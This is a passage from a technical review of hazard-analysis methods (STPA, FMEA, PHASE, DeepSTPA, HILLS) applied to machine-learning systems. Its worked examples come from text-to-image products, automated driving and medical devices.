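An entry that leads to every hazard and every loss doesn't help a team decide what to do first. Splitting it by type of requirement would help, since a late requirement about adult images mainly leads to harmful content, while one about which languages to keep mostly affects diversity. The entry also doesn't define "too late". For the emergency brake, it meant after the gap had become shorter than the stopping distance. Here the natural deadline is the start of training, because removing an image from the dataset afterwards doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

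The next step is to ask why the requirements would be late. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later published several loss scenarios for this boundary:

- The responsible-ML team has too many reviews to do at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters.
- The product team doesn't explain who will use the product and for what until late in the project, so the responsible-ML team can't write suitable requirements.
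- No policy exists for working out what the requirements should be, and the responsible-ML team has to improvise.
- Everyone assumes that the product's launch date takes precedence.

In the second scenario, the responsible-ML team is late because it is waiting for information from the team that complains about the delay. In STPA's terms, the responsible-ML team has a poor process model because it lacks feedback from lower in the control structure.

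Rismani and colleagues write that their STPA also produced safety requirements, but they don't publish them. An analyst could derive one directly from the entry: *the product team must not start training until it has received the filtering requirements and applied them to the dataset*. Anyone with access to the project's records could check compliance by comparing dates. But the rule alone would not relieve an overloaded team, and it would give managers a reason to grant exceptions. The scenarios suggest further constraints, such as requiring the product team to describe the intended use before it collects data and requiring someone outside that team to approve any exception.

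Late requirements are a common scheduling problem in large companies. The analysis links them to particular harms in the product, which gives the responsible-ML team a better argument for more time or staff. But the researchers did not observe a real team missing this deadline, so the study can't show how often it happens or how much harm it causes.

### FMEA at the same boundaries

For the FMEAs, the researchers gave every failure three scores from 1 to 10: for severity, for how often the cause occurs, and for how hard the failure is to detect. Multiplying these gives a risk priority number. The researchers scored three failures of the filter for sensitive data as follows:

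| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes no sensitive data | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | 9 × 7 × 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | 8 × 7 × 2 | 112 |

A filter that works most of the time ranks as a much higher priority than one that doesn't work at all, because a partial failure is more likely and harder to notice. This ranking is useful, and STPA doesn't provide one like it. But the scores are estimates on scales from the car industry, and small changes in them matter. If the team found a better way to notice partial failures and lowered the detection score from 5 to 2, the priority number would fall from 315 to 126, close to the score for removing harmless data.

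Across the three boundaries, STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions and FMEA produced 47 failure modes. The content of the lists is more informative than the equal totals, which are weak evidence of which method finds more. The researchers did not try to make the lists complete, and they applied FMEA to only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work. An entry in one list can also correspond to several in the other.

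Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words and words that only certain social groups use. The model would then learn less about what these words mean, and artists who use them would get worse results. Since new words often come from marginalized groups, the harm would fall more heavily on those groups. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed before for text-to-image models. They did not test it on a real filter, although a developer could do so quite easily by running a list of recent words through one.

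Only STPA found the problems in handovers between teams, such as the late requirements. The FMEA came close, listing the lack of a filtering requirement as a cause of the failure "sensitive data is not filtered". But it did not cover who should have set the requirement, for whom and by when, as STPA does.

STPA also revealed a missing feedback path at the second boundary. In the researchers' diagram, the product team adjusts the image model but doesn't see the results of the filter that checks the images, because the responsible-ML team designed that filter. If the product team limited the shapes and colours the model may generate, and the filter then blocked many harmless pictures of one kind, the product team would not learn this from the filter and might keep the wrong limits. In the FMEA for this boundary, feedback comes from users' complaints about the prompt filter, which the product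 team monitors, but users who never see a blocked image may not know what to complain about.

An FMEA could also have found the late requirements if the analyst had listed "send the filtering requirements" as a step, because lateness is an obvious way for that step to fail. But the researchers took their steps from the published description of the filters, which doesn't mention the teams. STPA requires the analyst to identify the controllers first, so the teams were in the diagram from the beginning. The comparison supports the modest claim that STPA directs attention to relations between teams that an FMEA of the technical steps will probably miss.

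Rismani and colleagues see a use for both FMEA and STPA. The group that processes the data could do an FMEA of its own work, since it knows each step well. STPA needs people with an overview of the models and teams, and it should start earlier because relations between teams are often harder to change than a single component.

### A hypothetical company and a single lead analyst

The first author led all six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each analysis took about 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews, and STPA and FMEA took about the same time. However, because the same person led both with the same information, ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. A fairer comparison would give each method to a separate team.

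Four authors had used FMEA and STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analyses. A participating developer could have said immediately whether product teams really don't see the output filter's results. The diagram shows one possible company structure, so each company would need to check whether that path is missing in its own organization.

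The researchers call their work illustrative and don't present it as a full safety analysis of any product. They checked their findings mainly by comparing them with published research and press reports, and counted a finding as new if they had not seen it there. This is a weak test for problems inside companies because, as they point out, companies usually keep such problems confidential. Product managers may already know about a problem that the researchers counted as new.

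Readers can check only some of the entries. The published lists contain all nine unsafe control actions for the filmmaker but only eight of the 16 for the filters. The same eight appear again under the heading for data processing, so most of the 22 entries for the training data are missing.

None of the three boundaries includes the inside of the image model. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to divide the network into components or to represent it as a control structure, and left this for later work. They still found over 50 hazards and failures without knowing what kind of model the product used, which is useful to a company that buys its model from someone else. But an analysis that excludes the inside of the model can't explain why a particular prompt produces a harmful image when nothing is wrong with the training data, the filters or the teams' work.

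### PHASE

In October 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon released a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems, which they have since revised. They call it PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They developed it from three case studies with three boundaries each. One is the text-to-image study again, with the same 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. The other two are medical:

- A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a linear regression model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness, in premature babies. It runs in "shadow mode", which means that doctors don't yet use its predictions.
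- Researchers in Canada are developing an artificial pancreas that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The work is still at the research stage.

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA, with its largest changes in the first. Analysts using it consider three kinds of loss: those covered by traditional safety work, such as injury; those from poor performance, such as wasted time; and what its developers call sociotechnical losses, such as a loss of privacy. Leveson and Thomas's definition of a loss already allowed all of these, but a machine learning team might not think of them without a reminder.

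According to the guideline, a boundary should contain the parts of the system that its designers have some control over. The choice also depends on how much information the analyst has and on what existing laws or policies require the analysis to cover. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon advise drawing boundaries around activities such as preparing data or using the product, and not around the model alone, because developers control the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns. The analyst chooses how many boundaries to draw.

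The second, practical consideration is how much public information is available. The researchers in the 2023 study chose their three boundaries because those areas had the most. This is risky, because an analyst who always does it will examine what companies are willing to publish and may leave out the areas with the worst problems.

The insulin case shows how much the choice of boundary affects what an analysis covers. For the device in operation, the hazards were doses that were too large or too small. The researchers found 17 unsafe control actions, including a faulty glucose reading and a pump that delivers at the wrong time, and none of them directly involved a social or ethical risk. At a second boundary, around the design of the learning software, they found a possible cause of unequal treatment. The simulated patients used for training may not represent some groups. The software may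 then learn doses that don't suit people in those groups, who would receive the wrong dose even though the device was working as designed.

For general-purpose products, PHASE recommends drawing the boundary around one particular output. The analysis uses the filmmaker's storyboard because someone can control the hazards there by changing the prompt, adjusting the filters or deciding not to publish. The results apply only to that use. A company whose product has many uses would need many such analyses, or a way to decide which uses matter most, which PHASE doesn't offer.

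In the second step of PHASE, a component's place in the control structure can change. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis warning, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a control action. The researchers' diagram of the first arrangement has two control actions, and their diagram of the second has three. A change in hospital policy can therefore create new unsafe control actions without changing the software. The prescription scores are similar because the law requires many doctors to consult them.

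The third step needed little change. The paper sorts unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and communication failures between teams. It adds that, with AI, whether an action is unsafe often depends more on its social setting than on its exact timing.

For the fourth step, PHASE adds a class of loss scenarios in which a model changes through retraining, updates or wider use, and the safeguards don't keep up. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe this class as unique to AI, which goes too far because STAMP already includes the idea that systems change over time and drift towards danger. The class is still useful because an update can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. But the case studies offer little evidence for it, since none of them followed a product through an update. The closest example in the published summaries is a team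 that reuses old filter thresholds for a new product.

PHASE also stops short of safety requirements, the result an engineer most needs. Its instructions end with loss scenarios and explicitly leave out how to turn these into requirements. PHASE does describe possible requirements. Some are technical, such as leaving a feature out of a dataset, while others set rules for how teams communicate or require an outside assessment of the product.

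PHASE's developers tested an early version with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems. They also presented it at a Stanford workshop and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in 2024. They revised the guideline based on the feedback, and they say the student pilot helped validate it. But they report no figures, such as how many hazards the students found or how closely two groups agreed on the same system. The trials may show that newcomers can follow the instructions, but they can't show that PHASE finds more hazards than ordinary STPA.

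Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and that an analyst can use the method's flexibility to leave out social factors. They note that commands and feedback poorly represent people who make decisions together. They suggest that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, apply PHASE to the same system and compare their lists. In their own case studies, the lead author carried out or led every analysis.

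## Drawing the control structure: learned perception in vehicles

After setting the boundary, the analyst draws the controllers inside it and what each one controls. This was easy for the radar-based emergency brake. If a neural network replaces the radar rule, the analyst must also decide whether the network is a sensor that informs a controller, the controller itself, or a process that someone else controls. The choice affects the rest of the analysis because in STPA the analyst looks for unsafe control actions only among commands, and only controllers give commands.

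### Sensor, controller or controlled process

Suppose a car's camera network fails to detect a pedestrian at night. Each placement leads to a different unsafe control action:

| Place of the network | Unsafe control action | What a constraint could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The braking controller does not brake for the pedestrian | How soon and how steadily the network reports pedestrians |
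| Controller | The network does not command braking for the pedestrian | When the network must command braking |
| Controlled process | The development team releases the network without testing it at night | Which images and tests the team needs before release |

When the network is drawn as a sensor, it sends "path clear" to a braking controller that a programmer wrote. An engineer can compare that output with the road, so it is easy to write a requirement for it. The analyst also has to ask what the controller does with a doubtful report, such as whether one "path clear" is enough for it to discard a pedestrian it registered a moment earlier. But the network has no row of its own in the table of unsafe control actions. It first appears in the fourth step, as a source of wrong feedback, and a hurried analyst may not ask why the feedback was wrong.

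A network drawn as a controller turns images directly into braking commands. The analyst applies all four types of unsafe control action to it and has to consider what happens when it and the driver disagree. The fourth step becomes harder because Leveson and Thomas distinguish a wrong process model from a flawed control algorithm, and this network may have no separate "path clear" value that an engineer could inspect. If the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian, the network may have failed to detect the person, or it may have detected them and responded badly.

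An analyst who treats the network as the controlled process puts it at the bottom of the diagram. The controller above it may be the development team, as in Jatho and colleagues' analysis of facial recognition, or a monitor that can overrule the network while the car is driving. If the diagram includes the development team, the analyst can list the choice of training images among the causes. But that diagram doesn't show a car approaching a pedestrian at 14 metres per second, so the analyst can't use it to set a limit in metres or seconds.

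An analyst can combine these placements, since the sensor in a diagram of the moving car can also be the controlled process in a diagram of its development. The choice is not obvious to practitioners either. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, by Yang, Di and colleagues from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the company Omnex, is about choosing a control structure for automated vehicles.

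### What the surveyed papers analyzed

The February 2023 survey by Qi and colleagues gives the best overview of this literature. They searched titles and abstracts for "STPA" or "STAMP" together with "Learning Enabled Systems", "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" or "Machine Learning", and found 144 papers. Removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing left 59, and a closer reading left 31. They excluded duplicates and papers that were under four pages, not in English, or impossible to retrieve.

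Of the 31 papers, 28 date from before 2023. The numbers were small at first, with no more than three papers in any year up to 2020, then rose to ten in 2021 and five in 2022. By object, the survey's table gives:

| Object | Papers |
|---|---|
| Road vehicles | 11 |
| Mobile robots and robots that work beside people | 6 |
| Ships | 5 |
| Drones, an underwater vehicle, a crane, a flight simulator and an aeronautical system | 5 |
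| A smart television and eHealth | 2 |
| No particular object | 2 |

The survey's text cites 13 papers on road vehicles, but two of these are the papers on the crane and the underwater vehicle.

Only two of the 31 papers, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2018) and Kaneko and colleagues (2020), modelled development as well as operation. Both deal with the safety and security of automated vehicles. The other 29 modelled only the system in use, so hardly anyone had drawn a learned component as something its developers control.

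It is less clear how many of the papers analyzed a learned component. The search accepted "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" as an alternative to "Machine Learning", and an automatic system, such as a crane, may have no learned components. Qi and colleagues say they kept only papers that combined STPA with "learning", but some of the titles suggest otherwise. One paper presents XSTAMPP, a software tool for carrying out STPA. Another, which the survey classes under autonomous ships, is about how people interact with an emergency shutdown system during ship-to-ship transfers of liquefied gas. A third uses ChatGPT to help with the analysis.

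The six robot papers are also less varied than they might appear, since Bensaci and colleagues wrote four of them. Two of their titles compare ways of organizing control, such as centralized against hierarchical. STPA suits such comparisons, but they concern which controller directs which robot, not what a robot has learned. Among the ship papers, Rokseth and colleagues (2019) used STPA to derive test cases as well as requirements.

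Titles are weak evidence of whether a paper analyzed a learned part, because a paper on self-driving cars may analyze a learned detector without naming it. The survey's table doesn't record this either, or where the part sat in the control structure. The survey therefore shows that researchers often applied STPA to automated systems, but it provides much less evidence of how well the method handled learning. It also omits a 2022 conference paper on a learned perception component whose full title contains both "STPA" and "Machine Learning".

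### Lane changes, emergency braking and test scenarios

In 2017 Asim Abdulkhaleq of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues proposed an STPA-based method for designing the architecture of fully automated vehicles. It was meant to be used early in development and to cover security, availability, reliability and maintainability as well as safety. Qi and colleagues list requirements and a new architecture among its results. A related paper, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), connected the method to the car industry's functional safety standard.

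ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when something malfunctions. In *Missing no Interaction*, Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) looked for hazards that can arise without a malfunction in Cruising Chauffeur, a motorway driving system that the car-parts maker Continental was developing. They analyzed only its lane changes and found 12 hazards, 14 unsafe control actions and 41 safety requirements. In one unsafe control action, the system requests a lane change when there is no gap in the target lane. One possible cause is that the system's process model contains a gap that doesn't exist.

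A safety expert had already brainstormed requirements for the same system. Only three of the expert's six lane-change requirements had a counterpart in the STPA results. The STPA missed motorcycles that overtake between lanes and the danger of changing lanes while handing control back to the driver. Even where the lists agreed, the STPA requirements were often more abstract. One forbids lane changes that traffic or road conditions don't allow. This covers blocking the corridor that drivers form for emergency vehicles, but a developer could easily implement the rule without considering that case.

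The STPA also contributed an entry the expert had missed, about the quality of road markings. It led the researchers to a new requirement that the car must not change lanes while it fails to detect the marking it would cross, since the line might be solid. This requirement is useful for a perception system, learned or not. The paper doesn't discuss machine learning, and its architecture puts all the sensors in one block called "Sense".

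Abdulkhaleq and colleagues considered only two traffic situations, while the expert typically considered a new one for each requirement. They suggest listing more situations at the start of an STPA. A control structure shows who can send a command or a report, but not motorcycles or emergency corridors, so the analyst needs another source for these.

In *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) analyzed automatic emergency braking for a vehicle that drives itself without human backup under certain conditions. The team, from the University of Waterloo and the companies QNX and Renesas, examined accidents and deliberate attacks in one process. They also developed a more structured way to write loss scenarios and used STPA to find gaps in existing designs. Qi and colleagues also list test cases among the results. Combining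 safety and security makes sense for perception, because a false report of an obstacle causes the same needless braking whether it comes from an attacker or a poorly trained network.

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads vehicle testing research at the University of Warwick and co-wrote the survey, extended STPA to produce test scenarios. Khastgir (2021), in *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*, reports interviews with testing experts in six countries, which showed a need to test how a system fails as well as how it works. Loss scenarios suit this purpose. If an analyst suspects that the network misses people in dark coats at night, a tester can check this by putting a dummy in a dark coat on a test track, without knowing anything about the network's internals. However, such a test can't uncover situations that nobody has suspected.

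### A neural network on the feedback path

The paper missing from the survey is *Application of STPA for the Elicitation of Safety Requirements*, by Acar Celik, Cârlan and colleagues, including Abdulkhaleq, who was by then at Bosch. They presented it at SAFECOMP (2022), a conference on computer safety. The programme lists their affiliations as the research institute fortiss, Edge Case Research, Bosch and BMW. Zimmermann (2022) describes their approach in detail in a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*.

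Acar Celik and colleagues combined STPA with two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The latter covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction because a function isn't good enough for the situation. According to Zimmermann, ISO 26262 contains no guidance on deep learning, and the measures in ISO 21448 were not designed for machine learning either. STPA was meant to fill part of this gap. Its first two steps overlap with the standards' steps for defining the system and its hazards. Its tables of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios then help engineers find faults under ISO 26262 and weak functions under ISO 21448.

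In this approach the network is part of a component that sends feedback to a controller, so it acts as a sensor. Acar Celik and colleagues considered two kinds of loss scenario especially relevant. In one, the controller receives incorrect feedback, and in the other, feedback doesn't arrive when the controller needs it, for example because the network's output comes too late.

Each scenario for incorrect feedback needs a triggering condition, an operating situation and a weakness in the network, which together produce the wrong output. For example, low sun could be the triggering condition, following another car on a motorway the situation, and poor resistance to glare the weakness. If the wrong output instead comes from an error in the network's implementation, the case falls under ISO 26262. The distinction matters because engineers can correct a programming error, but for a weakness they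 may have to retrain the network, add a sensor or restrict where the car may drive itself.

Every safety requirement then needs an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum length for a test drive combined with a maximum number of observed failures of each type. The engineers choose what to measure by stating the safety condition for a loss scenario and identifying what could undermine it. Zimmermann applies this to a network that must reliably recognize the car ahead in bad weather. The network might be brittle, so the engineers measure its robustness.

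This lets engineers trace a loss scenario to something they can measure, but the example leaves out the most difficult step, which is deciding in what weather and at what distance the network must recognize the car ahead. Until someone decides that, a robustness score has little value for safety. Zimmermann considers the approach close to standards engineers already use, but very theoretical, because putting the metrics into practice is a separate task.

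Later papers continue to examine how STPA fits with the standards. ISO 21448 suggests using STPA, but *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF Terminology Mapping and Methodological Extension* argues that the method needs adapting because terms such as "loss" have slightly different meanings in the two. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to show that weak AI perception can cause critical hazards even in components that the functional safety standard classes as "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is considered enough.

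### openpilot: neural networks as controllers

Zimmermann's thesis also applies STPA to openpilot, a driver-assistance program whose code Comma AI publishes. It can steer, accelerate and brake more than 200 car models, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. One neural network predicts from camera images where the car should go. Another uses a camera facing the driver to predict whether the driver is awake and which way their head is turned.

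Zimmermann drew each module that contains a network as a controller. The analysis produced eight hazards, 32 unsafe control actions and 19 loss scenarios, seven of which are hardware failures such as a broken cable.

This placement worked well for the module that monitors the driver. Its alert is a control action, so the analyst had to consider a missing alert, an unnecessary one, and one that comes too late or stops too soon. Two of the scenarios involve an alert that distracts a driver who was already paying attention. An analyst who drew the module only as a source of information could easily have overlooked this hazard.

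The results for the planning module show the weakness of the approach. In the module's six loss scenarios, a plan for speed or steering is missing, arrives late or ends too early. None of them covers a plan that arrives on time but relies on a wrong position for the car ahead. Zimmermann's table includes accelerating when this would bring the car too close to something, but no loss scenario traces this to a network's error.

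Norden and colleagues' simulation study of a modified openpilot, summarized by Zimmermann, found this kind of error. Sun glare shifted the system's estimate of where the car ahead was. The planner kept accelerating, and the car came too close or crashed. Dangerous situations occurred in about one of every 10,000 simulated drives of up to ten seconds, and failures were about twice as common in rain as in sunshine. The simulations left out driver monitoring, so they could not have found the distracting alert. It makes sense to use both methods because they found different problems.

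Zimmermann concludes that STPA finds generic weaknesses of neural networks but isn't suitable for checking whether errors occur inside one. Without data on a network's accuracy, it is also hard to estimate how often a loss scenario will happen.

One remedy in the thesis makes the network a controlled process. Following Gautham and colleagues, whose paper is among the 31 in the survey, engineers use the loss scenarios to design a monitor that checks the system as it runs and can replace an unsafe command with a safe one. The monitor could react to a reported speed of zero while the car is moving, or to an entirely black camera image. A diagram of openpilot's modules was enough for the STPA, but a monitor requires a much more detailed control structure that includes individual variables in the code, which is hard to draw for anyone who didn't write the program. A monitor will also detect a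 black image far more easily than a normal image in which the network has missed a pedestrian.

### From a missed pedestrian to a detection requirement

A numerical example is the easiest way to see how an analyst gets from a loss scenario to a requirement. A hypothetical car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its brakes take hold after 0.3 seconds and then slow it by 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 4.2 + 13.8 = 18 metres to stop. A camera network, drawn as a sensor in the control structure, processes 20 frames per second.

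In the loss scenario, a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in the car's path at night, in front of a dark van. The network fails to detect the pedestrian in several consecutive frames. The controller's process model keeps the value "path clear" until the car is less than 18 metres from the pedestrian.

The car travels 0.7 metres between frames, so three missed frames add about 2 metres. Up to 0.7 metres more can pass before the camera takes the first frame inside the chosen distance. The total is just under 21 metres, which leads to two constraints for speeds up to 50 km/h on a dry road:

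- *The network must not miss a pedestrian in the car's path in more than three consecutive frames once the pedestrian is within 21 metres.*
- *The controller must start to brake at the first report of a pedestrian in the car's path within 21 metres.*

The interaction between the two parts makes the second constraint necessary. A controller that waited until the gap was 18 metres might receive a report just before that point, then none for the next three frames, and brake too late. With this constraint, the car sometimes brakes up to 3 metres earlier than it needs to. Alternatively, the controller could treat a pedestrian as still present for a few frames after the last report.

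The requirement also has to state the driving conditions. If the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 28 metres to stop instead of 18. The requirement also has to define "pedestrian", for instance whether the word includes someone on a scooter. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 81% of them the same label. If people label training images no more consistently, the network will learn an unclear definition.

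Average accuracy doesn't show whether a network stays within the limit of three frames. Suppose two networks each miss a nearby pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 frames, so both are 99% accurate. The first network's misses are isolated, and the car stops every time. The second network's ten misses come in a row, starting as the car gets within 21 metres of a pedestrian. The car travels another 7 metres before the network reports the pedestrian, and hits them at 27 to 29 km/h. An average also gives a person on the pavement the same weight as one in front of the car, and developers can raise it by adding easy images to the test set.

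No test can prove that the network will never miss four frames in a row, so the requirement also needs an acceptance criterion like those of Acar Celik and colleagues. If the network stays within the limit in all 3,000 independent test runs in which the car approaches a pedestrian, the testers can be 95% confident that it will exceed the limit in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar runs.

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) worked through a more detailed example, a system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. They also started from a vehicle-level hazard and derived limits on consecutive errors, though they did not use STPA. The error in the car's estimated sideways position may exceed 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row. When the camera loses the lane markings, the system may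 extrapolate them from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds.

Developers usually train and compare networks by averages, so Shahbeigi and colleagues converted these limits into an accuracy of at least 88.9%, among other measures. The conversion depends heavily on how errors cluster. They wanted the probability of 143 consecutive wrong frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. If errors were independent, a network could meet this target with 86% of frames wrong. They assumed instead that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame, which reduces the permitted error rate to 2.7%. The 88.9% accuracy they chose allows about four times that rate, which they justify by other safeguards and validation results. They warn that the calculation doesn't cover errors that a particular input triggers every time, such as those from a gap in the training data, which developers have to eliminate before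 the car goes on the road.

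## Tracing causes into training and the network

A gap in the training data can make a network miss the same kind of pedestrian every time. The fourth step of an STPA should uncover such a cause, but the analysis often stops before reaching it. If the loss scenario ends with "the network misclassified the pedestrian", an engineer can add a sensor or limit the car's speed at night, but doesn't know what to change in the network.

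In a 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues identified two gaps in the analyses they surveyed. Only two of the 31 papers modelled development as well as the deployed system, so most left out causes such as a poor choice of training data. All of them treated the learned component as a single unit, so they could not identify causes inside it. Qi and colleagues proposed an extended method, DeepSTPA, to close both gaps.

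### An emergency brake that learns from rewards

The case study for DeepSTPA is an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error training as the artificial pancreas. The software tries out actions in a practice environment, often a simulation, and receives a reward or a penalty after each step. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

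r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many systems also estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a hypothetical brake loses 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 5 points for braking hard. If driving on carries a 30% chance of hitting someone, its value is about −300. Braking has a value of −5, so the car brakes. This can go wrong in at least two ways:

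- The developers forget the 5-point penalty. Nothing in the reward then discourages the car from braking hard on a clear road with another vehicle close behind.
- The software rarely met pedestrians at night during practice, and it estimates the value of driving on at −2. Since −2 is higher than −5, the car doesn't brake.

DeepSTPA can represent both errors. Its diagram includes the usual loop of controller, brakes and car, along with loops for preparing the practice environment, training and evaluation. In these added loops, people make decisions about the software before it reaches a road, as the development team does in the facial recognition case. More loops represent the layers of the network, which are stages of calculation that each pass results to the next. Qi and colleagues give five examples of unsafe control actions, ranging from an incomplete reward function to an error in an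 estimated value, and derive four requirements.

An engineer can do more with "the reward function has no penalty for needless braking" than with "the network made a mistake", because the missing penalty leads directly to the constraint that the reward function must penalize hard braking when the path is clear. A reviewer can check this before training starts, and a tester can then count needless stops in simulation.

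Most of the four published requirements, however, describe standard practice in training. An experienced team would probably follow them without an STPA, and they contain little that is specific to emergency brakes. The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on plain STPA is also weak. Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, did the comparison themselves by applying both methods to the brake and rating them qualitatively. Nobody counted how many real faults each method found, or checked whether a brake built to the extra requirements had fewer collisions.

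### Hyperparameters, kernels and the meaning of control

DeepSTPA's added loops may also include things that aren't control. Leveson and Thomas write that control takes more than the ability to influence something. It involves purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and typically includes supervising whatever is lower in the hierarchy.

Some training decisions easily meet this definition, such as the choice of the discount factor γ, a hyperparameter (a setting that developers choose before training). Suppose the car's software decides ten times a second whether to brake, and has one last chance to prevent a collision three seconds later. The shape ahead has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. With γ = 0.99, driving on has a value of −1,000 × 0.1 × 0.99³⁰, or about −74, and the car brakes. With γ = 0.9, the value is about −4.2, which is better than the −5 for braking, so the car drives on.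 The team that chose 0.9 made a purposeful decision, and could have observed its effects in simulation and changed it. An analyst can therefore write it as an unsafe control action with all five parts that Leveson and Thomas require: the development team (source) provides (type) a discount factor of 0.9 (control action) for a car that must react to dangers three seconds ahead (context), which leads to H-1 (link to a hazard).

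In an image network, a developer's choice of kernel size (the width of the small patch that a layer processes at a time) can be a control action. The layer itself only multiplies and adds numbers and passes them on, without pursuing a goal or supervising anything.

When a car doesn't brake because an estimated value is wrong, the unsafe control action is the failure to brake, and the wrong estimate is its cause. Leveson and Thomas treat badly tuned conventional controllers the same way. The numerical settings represent the controller's assumptions about how the process will respond, and wrong settings count as a flaw in the process model.

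Plain STPA could arguably already cover training errors. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a slide presentation on STPA, has a diagram of control flaws that lists "flaws in creation" among the reasons for an inadequate control algorithm. An analyst could include an incomplete reward function there without drawing new loops.

A control loop with a named team, a decision and a feedback path prompts an analyst to ask who wrote the reward function, what that person knew about traffic, and whether test results reached them in time. An entry for "flaws in creation" doesn't prompt those questions, and hardly anyone used it to trace causes into training. The labels in the loop shouldn't matter too much. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results, because a problem missed in the third step tends to turn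 up in the fourth. Wrongly calling a kernel size a control action does little harm if someone then checks it.

This defence works well for the training loops, since only the developers can correct a reward function or a gap in the practice environment. It is less convincing for the layers, because even if an analyst could show that the fourth layer loses the outline of a person in a dark coat, the developers would probably still change the data, the reward or the design and retrain the network.

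### Two HAZOP methods from 2022

DeepSTPA grew out of HILLS, an earlier method that adapts HAZOP and its guide words to systems with learned parts. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) introduced HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock.

HILLS has three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. For the two lower levels, it redefines the guide words "part of", "less" and "more", so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. It also adds five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). DeepSTPA reuses four of the guide words.

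The entries become less useful as they move from the system to its development and then to the network. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path. One possible cause is that no data arrive from the camera, and the remedies include acoustic guidance and keeping a safe distance when uncertain, both of which a designer can build. At the development level, wrong labels make predictions less accurate, and the remedies include checking the labels. Inside the network, one listed cause of wrong outputs is an unsuitable kernel size, and the remedy is to match the kernel size to the size of the dataset. The entry gives no way to recognize a match or to tell which objects the robot will miss without one. Another listed cause is too few layers, and the remedy is to add more.

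To connect the levels, Qi and colleagues looked for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" during development might explain "no action" in the water. They acknowledged that experts may choose different words for the same cause, which would hide the connection. They also sketched a network of probabilities to link causes with remedies, using made-up numbers for illustration. They assumed that remedies at higher levels are easier, so a team that has already dealt with every hazard can stop before it reaches the inside of the neural network.

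Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, considered STPA suitable for a whole vehicle but thought that a model of information flows fitted a perception system better. They analysed the point where the perception system passes its picture of the world to the decision-making software, rather than the inside of the network. The decision-making software has nothing to check that picture against, so a correct decision rule can still produce a dangerous manoeuvre if the picture is wrong.

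They reinterpreted nine of HAZOP's standard guide words for perception and added a tenth:

| Guide word | Meaning for a perception system |
|---|---|
| No or not; part of | It misses something that is there |
| Less | It misses several things |
| As well as | It reports something that isn't there |
| More | It reports several things that aren't there or aren't relevant |
| Other than | It puts an object in the wrong class |
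| Reverse | It gets a sign wrong, for example for an approaching pedestrian |
| Early; late | It identifies an object sooner or later than safe behaviour requires |
| Intermittent | An object or its class comes and goes between images |

The last row comes from experience with malfunctions. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, an example of "late". In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly reclassified her, and each time the software discarded the record of her earlier movement. As a result, at one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road.

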